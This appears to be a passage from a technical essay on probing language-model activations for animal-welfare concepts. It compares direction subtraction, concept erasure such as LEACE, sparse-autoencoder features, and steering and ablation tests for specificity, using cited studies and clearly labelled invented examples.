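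In August 2025, CaML reported using persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits, to measure how its training data changed Llama 3.1 70B. The data moved the model towards compassion and slightly away from unhelpfulness, and may also have made it less open-minded. Unless the compassion vector came from separate texts about animals and people, a shift along it can't distinguish compassion for animals from compassion for people.

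The MLSys conference lists a poster on a related question, Gupta and Brazilek's *Speciesism in the Assistant Axis*, but gives no method or results. The axis in the title comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which extracted activation vectors for hundreds of characters and found that their main axis of variation measures how far a model is from its default assistant persona. In February 2026, CaML announced work on how far that default persona is from compassion.

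A test for speciesism, giving beings less moral weight because of their species, would compare the assistant persona's distance from compassion for animals with its distance from compassion for people, with both compassion vectors computed from texts in the same style. Distance from compassion for animals alone wouldn't be evidence of speciesism. According to Anthropic, the assistant persona is close to helpful, professional characters, and professional prose may be far from emotional prose of any kind.

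## Subtracting the broader concept and searching for a narrower feature

When an animal-welfare probe also responds to moral concern in general, a researcher can try to make its direction more specific without writing new training texts. One way is to subtract the broader concept from the direction. The other is to look for a narrower direction that the model may already use. Researchers can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

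### Subtracting one direction from another

As with the overlapping directions earlier, the remedy is to subtract the part of one direction that lies along the other, which is called projection. If w is the probe's direction and u the broader concept's direction, both of length one, the result is

w′ = w − (w · u)u

Subtracting w's projection onto u removes a fraction c² of w's squared length, where c is the cosine similarity between w and u. The average cosine between two of Reblitz-Richardson's foundation directions is 0.26, so subtracting one from another would typically remove about 7%, and w′ would still have a cosine of 0.97 with w. The average of several foundation directions is a better estimate of general moral concern than a single one. If every pair of the six directions had a cosine of 0.26, subtracting the average of the other five from care would remove 17% of its squared length.

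The formula stops the probe from responding to the broader concept only if u is the direction in which that concept moves activations. A trained classifier's weights may point in a different direction. In the earlier invented example, animal welfare (a) and unfairness (b) had a cosine of 0.5, and the clean direction for reading unfairness was b − 0.5a. This direction is perpendicular to a, so subtracting the component along it from a difference of means for animal welfare changes nothing, and a text about an unfair wage still scores half as high as one about hen cruelty. The correct u would have been a difference of means for unfairness, computed from balanced texts.

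Even after a correct subtraction, the two scores can still be correlated across a set of texts. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the scores w′ · h and u · h is

w′ᵀΣu

This needn't be zero when w′ · u is zero. Suppose that w′ = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), and that emotional language raises both coordinates, so that

Σ = [1 0.6; 0.6 1]

The directions are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.6. Subtracting another 0.6u gives (1, −0.6), whose score is uncorrelated with the score along u, but adding only the broader concept to a text now lowers its animal-welfare score. A correlation between the scores is therefore a reason to look for a third property, such as emotional language, rather than to keep subtracting until the correlation disappears.

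### Removing a concept from the activations

Concept erasure changes the activations themselves, so that no linear probe can recover the unwanted concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to do this called iterative nullspace projection. The researcher labels a set of activations for the unwanted concept, trains a linear classifier to predict the labels, and then removes the component of every activation along the classifier's weights. A new classifier can often still predict the labels using another direction, so the researcher repeats the training and removal until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

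Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors for 7,500 each of male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished the two genders with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They had chosen the gendered words by their position along one direction, the difference between "he" and "she", but report that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. Choosing words along one direction can produce differences along others because, as the covariance formula shows, a word's position along one direction can predict its position along another.

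Every round also removes a dimension from the activations, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated projections keep shrinking them. But many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

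*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probes, is convex. One projection can therefore be enough if it removes the difference of means, because that makes the class means equal, which removing a trained classifier's weights generally doesn't do.

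Their own method, LEACE, reaches equal means with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift. It has three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening).
2. Remove the directions that correlate with the label.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For a yes-or-no concept, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that step 2 removes at most one direction. If Σ is invertible, the whole edit then simplifies to

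r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference of means and μ the overall mean. The fraction estimates how much of the concept an activation contains, and the edit subtracts that multiple of δ. The estimate uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which is Fisher's discriminant. A plain projection subtracts along δ too, but it also measures the amount along δ. It therefore makes larger changes to activations that vary in that direction for unrelated reasons.

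The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to compute the means. On new texts, harm might move activations in a somewhat different direction, and part of that shift would remain. The guarantee also applies only to convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that equal means don't force every linear score to have chance-level AUROC. Suppose every neutral text scores 0, while 90% of the texts about harm score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, so a logistic-regression probe can't improve on a constant guess. Yet the score's AUROC is 0.9, and on a balanced set a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of texts correctly.

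A concept can also remain readable within a subgroup. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, gender is unreadable across a dataset of professions but still readable among nurses. They address this by training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. Similarly, harm might raise a probe's score in texts about animals and lower it in texts about people. The mean scores for texts with and without harm could then be equal overall, although the probe would still respond to harm in texts about animals.

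### When the broader concept contains the target

When the unwanted concept contains the target, erasing it can push the other texts about that concept below neutral texts on a probe for the target. Suppose that half of the moral texts in a dataset concern animal welfare, and that a researcher erases moral concern. Moral and neutral texts must now have the same average score on every linear probe. If the animal-welfare texts score 1 point above the neutral ones on average, the other moral texts must average 1 point below them. The probe now separates cruelty to hens from cruelty to a prisoner, but it gives the text about the prisoner a lower animal-welfare score than a description of a hotel room.

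SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, doesn't avoid this problem. It reduces the activations' covariance with the unwanted concept to zero while keeping their covariance with the target the same, as described in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026). This helps when ordinary erasure would destroy too much of the target. But if moral and neutral texts have the same mean score and the animal-welfare texts still score above it, the other moral texts must score below the neutral ones on average.

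A better procedure is to compute the erasure from only neutral texts and texts with moral concerns other than animal welfare, then apply it to all the texts, including those about animal welfare. The other moral texts then score the same as the neutral ones on average, while the animal-welfare texts can still differ from both. Animals should appear equally often in the two groups used to compute the erasure. For example, the moral texts could include complaints about how farms pay the people who feed the hens. Otherwise, the erasure may remove some information about animals along with the moral concern.

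Harm is harder to subtract because it's often what the complaint is about. If a researcher takes the harm out of "Keeping hens in cages too small to spread their wings is cruel", it's debatable how much concern for the hens is left. In the earlier nested example, where the two concepts had a cosine of 0.89, projecting out the broader one removes 80% of the narrower one's squared length. The gap between animal-welfare texts and neutral texts shrinks from 1.12 to 0.5, while the noise stays the same. At a cosine of 0.26, the projection would remove only 7% of the squared length.

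That drawback is acceptable for a probe that has to distinguish concern for hens from concern for prisoners, but a probe that only has to flag texts about animal welfare for a human reader should probably keep the shared component. Researchers can also report separate scores for harm and for what remains after the subtraction, and require both to be high before calling a text a complaint about harm to animals.

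Removing the broader concept from real activations may help only partly, as with Klein's restaurant probe. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for animal welfare.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Subtraction requires a researcher to name the unwanted concept. Sparse autoencoders need no labels during training. The network learns to approximate each activation as

h ≈ f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + b

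where each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, come with 32,768 or 131,072 features. The hope is that each feature will represent one concept, since a concept that appears rarely can have an entry of its own.

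The strength of a feature is usually a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a constant, with results below a cut-off set to zero. Each feature is therefore a linear probe with a threshold, but one that wasn't trained to detect a particular concept. It can mix concepts for some of the same reasons as any other probe. If suffering and animal welfare nearly always occur together in the training text, training favors one feature for both over two separate features.

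The penalty also affects how a dictionary represents broad and narrow concepts. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Animal welfare might become separate features for factory farming, abandoned pets and whaling. Each would be a poor detector of animal welfare as a whole, even if it never responded to anything else. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an important feature can be spread over several dictionary entries in this way, citing work by Chanin and colleagues on splitting and absorption.

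In absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a broad feature's work. As an invented example, let moral concern contribute a vector m, and let animal welfare add a further vector r, with both of length 1 and perpendicular. A text about hen cruelty then has the activation m + r. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active features for hen cruelty | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
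| m and r | both | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| m and (m + r)/√2 | only the second | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses fewer features and less total strength, so training favours it. Its feature for moral concern is active for the prisoner and the unfair wage but stays at zero for the hens. A researcher who saw only that feature might conclude that the model doesn't treat cruelty to hens as a moral matter.

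The narrow feature has to be inactive when the activation is m and active when the activation is m + r, and reading along r alone achieves this. It therefore doesn't respond to other moral concerns, which is what a researcher who subtracts moral concern wants. But its dictionary direction, (m + r)/√2, has a cosine of 0.71 with m, and that cosine understates how specific the feature is.

### Features near the care direction

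Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break their moral foundation directions into smaller parts. At every fourth layer of four models, they took the ten features whose dictionary directions were closest to each foundation's direction. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and asked GPT-5.1 to describe what the passages had in common. They let GPT-5.1 assign a feature to a moral foundation, but instructed it not to force a moral reading. Three psychologists and two computer science students checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

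The leading example is that care in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B divides into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The published table supports only the first, which is labeled "Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity". The feature cited for emotional distress is listed under authority and labeled "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes". This could be a misprint, since another feature from the same layer has a label about traumatic tragedies and collective suffering. Even so, tragedies such as school shootings don't clearly involve emotional rather than physical suffering.

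The physical-suffering feature is interesting for animal welfare because its sample passage describes maggots eating rabbits alive. The passage is about an infestation, not how people treat rabbits, so the feature may respond to animal suffering even when the text makes no moral complaint. It may just as well respond to gore. One passage isn't enough to tell, and the label mentions neither animals nor gore.

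Many of the other features near the care direction concern health and safety. Their sample passages include advice on preventing tooth decay and, in Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions of low-calorie food. GPT-5.1 did not assign any feature to loyalty with high confidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited number of documents. I think the list usefully shows what a care direction may contain, but it is weak evidence that care has been separated into its natural parts.

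### What a label leaves untested

Neuronpedia, the online catalogue, has at least two features for Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic labels mention animal welfare:

| | Base model, layer 29 | Instruction-tuned model, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "references to animal welfare and ethical treatment of animals" | "animal welfare and ethics" |
| Labelled by | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Share of tokens where it is active | 0.097% | 0.000% |
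| Words it makes more likely | "animal", "cruelty", "slaughter", "factory" | "movements", "theta", "option" |

The layer-15 feature comes from the same collection that Yu and colleagues used for this model. Its activity rounds to zero, and none of the promoted words listed on Neuronpedia relate to its label, so there's little reason to trust the label.

The layer-29 feature is more promising, since the words it promotes fit its label. But it is near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations increasingly reflect the model's prediction of the next word. The feature could just be active when "animal cruelty" or "factory farm" is a likely continuation. A press release defending factory farms might then activate it as strongly as a protest against them.

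A label can't rule this out because the labelling procedure usually starts from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Even if those passages all concern animal welfare, the feature may also respond to other moral complaints, and it may not respond to many other texts about animal welfare. The human checks by Yu and colleagues have the same limitation because the reviewers judged whether the top passages matched the assigned foundation.

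The crossed set of texts about moving a dog or a child would test either a sparse feature or an ordinary probe. For a sparse feature, as for a logistic probe, the researcher should calculate the interaction from the weighted sum before applying the cut-off. The cut-off sets low values to zero, which can make a purely additive feature look specific to the combination.

### Sparse features against ordinary probes

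Sparse features have not outperformed ordinary probes at detecting named concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini generated texts containing each concept, with 144 examples for training and about 72 for testing. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
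| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Sparse feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier that sees only word counts | 0.914 |
| Sparse feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The last row is direct evidence about the automatic labels. The 500 concepts were the labels of sparse features, and each feature had to detect the concept in its own label. Choosing a feature by its performance on labelled examples instead closes 90% of the gap to the difference of means. The dictionaries therefore usually contain a decent detector, but the automatic label often leads to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, so better labels might narrow the gap.

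Concepts are usually much rarer in real text than in a balanced test. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of texts contained the concept. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score then fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for features chosen by label and from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged.) An animal-welfare monitor would face a similar imbalance between positive and negative texts.

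These results don't show which method isolates a concept best. Word counts alone do nearly as well as the best sparse feature, so vocabulary explains much of the performance. The benchmark's difficult negatives use a word in another sense. For animal welfare, a negative might mention a phone battery instead of a battery cage. A probe that responds to all suffering or all moral complaints could easily pass this test.

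In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested sparse features in settings where they might have an advantage, such as scarce data, noisy labels, or test texts that differ from the training texts. Sparse features sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. They also seemed useful for spotting spurious correlations in a dataset, but simpler methods did about as well. A researcher who suspects that a probe has learned the concept of suffering may still be able to generate hypotheses quickly by reading the labels of the probe's most important sparse features.

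Zhao and colleagues later proposed using the dictionary to clean an ordinary probe. They keep only the features whose average strengths differ most between texts with and without the concept, reconstruct the activations from those features, and compute a new direction. They tested this direction only by steering, and the gains were uneven. The method may remove random noise, but it isn't designed to remove correlated concepts. If 90% of the animal-welfare texts mention suffering and 10% of the others do, a suffering feature will be among the first it keeps.

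## Steering and ablation as tests of specificity

The methods so far use a model's activations to classify texts, which can't show whether the model itself uses the information. To find that out, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. Steering adds a concept direction v of length one, with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes the direction:

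h′ = h − (v · h)v

Steering tests whether adding more of a direction to the model's activations is enough to change its behaviour, and ablation tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on that direction. Either can also test specificity, because changing a direction specific to one concept should affect behaviour related to that concept and leave other behaviour the same.

Ablation also needs a sensible replacement value. Suppose neutral texts average 3 along v and animal-welfare texts average 4. Setting every text's value to 0 shifts even the neutral texts by 3 on average, so most of the change is unrelated to animal welfare. Setting it to 3 leaves the average neutral text unchanged. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may encode the same information along other directions, as the word vectors with dozens of gender directions did.

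### What a full test measures

A full test steers along each concept's direction in turn, at several strengths, and measures the effect on every category each time. In these invented results, a model rates its agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and each number is the change in its average rating.

| Added direction | Animal welfare | Human welfare | Fairness | Non-moral statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
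| Animal welfare | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Human welfare | +0.30 | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Fairness | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| 95% of random directions | −0.10 to +0.10 | −0.10 to +0.10 | −0.10 to +0.10 | −0.10 to +0.10 |

The animal-welfare direction also raises agreement with statements such as "Tea tastes better than coffee" by 0.25, so half of its effect on animal welfare may be a tendency to agree with anything. Subtracting that leaves 0.25 for animal welfare, 0.10 for human welfare and 0.05 for fairness, a much smaller but fairly specific effect. A researcher who measured each direction only on its own category would miss the general rise in agreement and count three successes, all far outside the random range.

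The random directions must have the same length as the concept direction and be added at the same layer. Even then they are a weak control, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any direction that affects the later layers. Directions for non-moral concepts such as formality would be a stronger control.

Strong steering can push activations so far outside their normal range that the model writes nonsense, which can be mistaken for a change in moral view. The test should therefore measure fluency and compare results only at steering strengths where the text is still coherent.

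Side effects of steering have to be measured with probes at a later layer or in the model's output. At the steered layer, adding a steering vector αv changes the score of any probe with weights w by α(w · v), before any further computation. The care and fairness directions that Reblitz-Richardson found in the middle of OLMo-2 1B have a cosine of 0.26. If both sets of weights have length one, adding the care direction there raises the fairness score by 26% as much as the care score, which only repeats the cosine.

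### Steering on a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along their five moral foundation directions, which had separated Reddit posts only modestly. They shifted the activation of the prompt's last token by up to 20% of the typical activation length at that layer, both towards and away from the foundation. They then measured the models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which asks for ratings from 1 to 5. Instead of sampling answers, they calculated the expected rating from the probability p of each option:

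rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

They fitted a line to the scores at seven strengths at every layer. A layer qualified if its slope was positive and the line explained at least 90% of the variation. At least one layer qualified in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the response to almost any small change is close to linear. If S is the questionnaire score and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the activation, then

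S(α) ≈ S(0) + α(v · ∇S)

A random direction would also give a nearly straight line. Its slope would probably be smaller, but the criterion only requires a positive slope, and the search covers every layer. If random directions had a 50% chance of a positive slope at each layer, independently of the others, at least one of five layers would have a positive slope 97% of the time. Yu and colleagues report no results for random directions, so it's unclear how many of the 68 successes a random direction could also have achieved.

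The paper reports only the matching foundation's score for each direction, so the results also don't show whether steering along the care direction changed the fairness score. Even a large increase in the matching score can't show specificity, because all five directions could share a component for general moral concern, or one that makes the model choose higher numbers. Each direction could then raise all five scores and still pass its own test.

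The slopes differ between foundations. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the rating rose by 0.239 per unit of α for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for sanctity, but by only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training has partly merged loyalty and authority with the social conventions subtracted to get each direction. That may be right, but each slope comes from a different direction and a different set of questions, so the differences are weak evidence about side effects.

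Steering with the combined directions of the ten sparse features closest to each foundation produced a steeper slope than steering with the foundation direction itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. However, many of those features seem to represent things like health advice or organisational management, so the stronger response could easily come with broader side effects.

To check for general damage, Yu and colleagues used 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Within the main range of strengths, steering along foundation directions lowered accuracy by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they tested. Steering with sparse features lowered it by up to 3.45 points across four models. The check is uninformative for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B because it scored 26% without steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Every measurement uses the probabilities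 of a single answer token, so none of them tests whether the steered models still write fluently.

### Other values and political ideology

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues did measure effects outside the questionnaire. They steered models along the difference between care and authority and gave them 21 questions based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, plus one about their political views, from very liberal to very conservative. Based on research with people, the researchers expected steering towards care to raise universalism and benevolence, lower tradition and conformity, and make the political answer more liberal.

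Yu and colleagues tracked these four values and two summary scores in all 14 models, and 64 of the 84 resulting slopes (76%) had the predicted sign. Political ideology moved as predicted in only four models, moved the opposite way in six, and hardly moved in the other four. They attribute this to the noise of a single question and to post-training that discourages models from taking political positions.

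The 84 slopes are far from independent, because the summary scores partly repeat the individual values and the slopes within a model tend to be right or wrong together. At least five of the six slopes were right in ten models, but all six were wrong in the base version of Mistral-7B. If each model counted as one coin flip, ten or more successes out of 14 would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Many of the effects are also small. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted lines imply that the strongest steering towards care lowered conformity by about 0.24 rating points and raised universalism by 0.07.

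It's debatable whether such shifts count for or against the direction. Yu and colleagues take them as a sign that steering affects moral concepts and not just answers to one questionnaire. But a drop in conformity is a side effect for someone who wants to change only care. The drop might also come entirely from the authority half of the direction, which steering alone can't separate from the care half.

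### Features that detect one concept and change several

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full test, although none of its concepts is moral. The researchers used a formal grammar to generate sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), so they could control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together in the 382,459 training sentences. They used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

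Each of their linear probes was accurate on its own concept and close to chance on the others. The published moral foundation results don't include this test. Sparse features also looked well separated, since most were informative about only one concept, although recovering a concept fully generally took about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the sparse feature that correlated best with each concept, setting it to five times its highest strength in the training data. So the steered directions were sparse features, not probe weights. Probes on the model's final layer measured how far every concept moved. The target concept usually moved as intended, but so did several unrelated ones. They summarise this as

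selectivity = size of the effect on the target / summed sizes of the effects on other concepts

A selectivity of 1 means that the target moved as much as everything else combined. The averages for three kinds of sparse autoencoder were mostly well below that:

| Sparse autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (a standard design) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
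| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (fixed number of active features) | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between texts | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Trained on differences between texts | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the effect on the target. That total covers seven to nine other labels, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so the average side effect is 0.4 to 0.5 times as large as the intended effect. The score is slightly too strict, because a shift in tense probably counts twice, once for past and once for present. But even the most selective feature in any setting scored only 1.29.

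Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect on selectivity. Correlated texts are a major reason probes mix concepts, but they don't seem to be the main reason for these side effects.

Steering with a single feature affects several concepts, and interference between features doesn't explain this either. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of the two separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). They tentatively explain the finding with earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. If so, a feature can detect a concept cleanly and still be a poor guide to what steering with it will do.

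The sentences in this study are artificial and the steering is far stronger than anything the features do on their own, which may exaggerate the side effects. Still, the study shows that a good cross-scoring table for a set of moral probes wouldn't guarantee selective steering.

### Preliminary checks on moral foundation directions

Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating a foundation's direction in OLMo-2 7B selectively disturbed the model's continuations for that foundation, and that adding the direction shifted them more as the strength increased. The selective effect of ablation may not show specificity, because the checks included no random directions or matched controls. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that removing or amplifying any stable direction might have a similar effect. The largest steering effects also occurred at a strength of 20, well outside the normal range of activations.

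Ablation would show some selectivity even if the model made no special use of the direction. It changes an activation by |v · h|, which is usually larger for texts that contain the concept, since v was chosen to separate them from neutral texts. If care texts average 4 along the care direction and fairness texts average 1, ablation moves the care activations four times as far on average. A fair control would move each text's activation the same distance along a random direction. If ablation affected the care texts more than this control did, the direction would matter, not just the size of the edit.

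The table collects what each experiment measured outside its target.

| Experiment | Effect on the target | Effect on other concepts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, each foundation | near-linear in 68 of 70 cases | not reported | no other foundations or random directions |
| Yu and colleagues, care minus authority | used to choose the layer | predicted sign in 64 of 84 value slopes and 4 of 14 for ideology | can't separate more care from less authority |
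| Mueller and colleagues | usually as intended | on average larger in total than the target effect | artificial sentences, no moral concepts |
| Reblitz-Richardson | continuations change under both interventions | smaller under ablation | no random or matched controls |

### Good detectors that steer badly

A probe used only to detect animal welfare in a text doesn't need steering or ablation tests. Researchers can test it directly with edited texts, and it doesn't matter whether the model would behave differently without the direction. Steering and ablation become necessary when someone claims that the model relies on the direction, or wants to use it to change the model.

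The two jobs can even require different directions. In the earlier invented example, animal welfare moves activations along a and unfairness along b, with a cosine of 0.5. The clean detector for animal welfare is a − 0.5b, and the clean detector for unfairness is b − 0.5a. Here is how steering along two different directions changes their scores:

| Added vector | Animal-welfare score | Unfairness score |
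|---|---|---|
| a | +0.75 | 0 |
| a − 0.5b | +0.75 | −0.375 |

Adding a to the activations strengthens the representation of animal welfare and changes nothing else. Adding a − 0.5b, the clean detector's weights, also weakens the representation of unfairness, because the detector works by subtracting b. But a − 0.5b is the better detector, because it ignores unfairness and a does not. Its side effects in steering are therefore not a reason to reject it as a detector.

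The results for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that a direction can steer a model effectively even when it detects the concept poorly. Yu and colleagues found the model's fairness direction partly entangled with social conventions, and at some layers Reddit posts about fairness scored lower along it than the comparison posts. Yet steering along the fairness direction changed the matching questionnaire score more than steering along any other foundation except care. The comparison isn't exact, because the layer that steers best may not be one where detection fails, and steering could partly have made the model give higher ratings in general.

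### Side effects that may belong to the concept

The opposite objection is that a correct intervention should have some side effects. Someone who comes to care more about hens may well come to care more about pigs, and perhaps about farm workers. A model trained on human writing might have learned these links. A direction that changed only the model's responses about animal welfare could then be less faithful to the concept than one with a few side effects.

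I think this is a good reason not to demand zero in every other column, but it would not explain every side effect, such as steering sentiment changing the tense of a sentence or an animal-welfare direction making a model more likely to choose tea. Some links that would be natural in people, such as the one between care and liberal politics, also didn't appear in most of the models that Yu and colleagues steered.

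Correlations between people's moral concerns are a poor guide to how large the side effects of steering should be. People who care about animals may also care about fairness because of their upbringing or politics, in which case making someone care more about animals wouldn't change their views on fair wages. A better comparison would use a system prompt to tell the model to care deeply about animals, and measure how much its ratings for human welfare and fairness also change. Suppose the prompt raises animal welfare by 0.5 and human welfare by 0.1, while steering raises them by 0.5 and 0.4. The extra 0.3 would be hard to attribute to the meaning of animal welfare. The prompt might also have side effects, so several differently worded prompts would be better than one.

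A researcher could run this test for animal welfare in Llama 3.1 8B using CaML's published directions. They would add the difference-of-means direction to the layer 12 activations while the model rates statements about hens, prisoners, wages and tea, then repeat the test with the classifier's weights and with random directions of the same length. If the ratings for hens and prisoners rose equally and those for wages and tea did not change, the direction would probably represent compassion in general. That would also help explain how training on animal welfare could make a model kinder to people.
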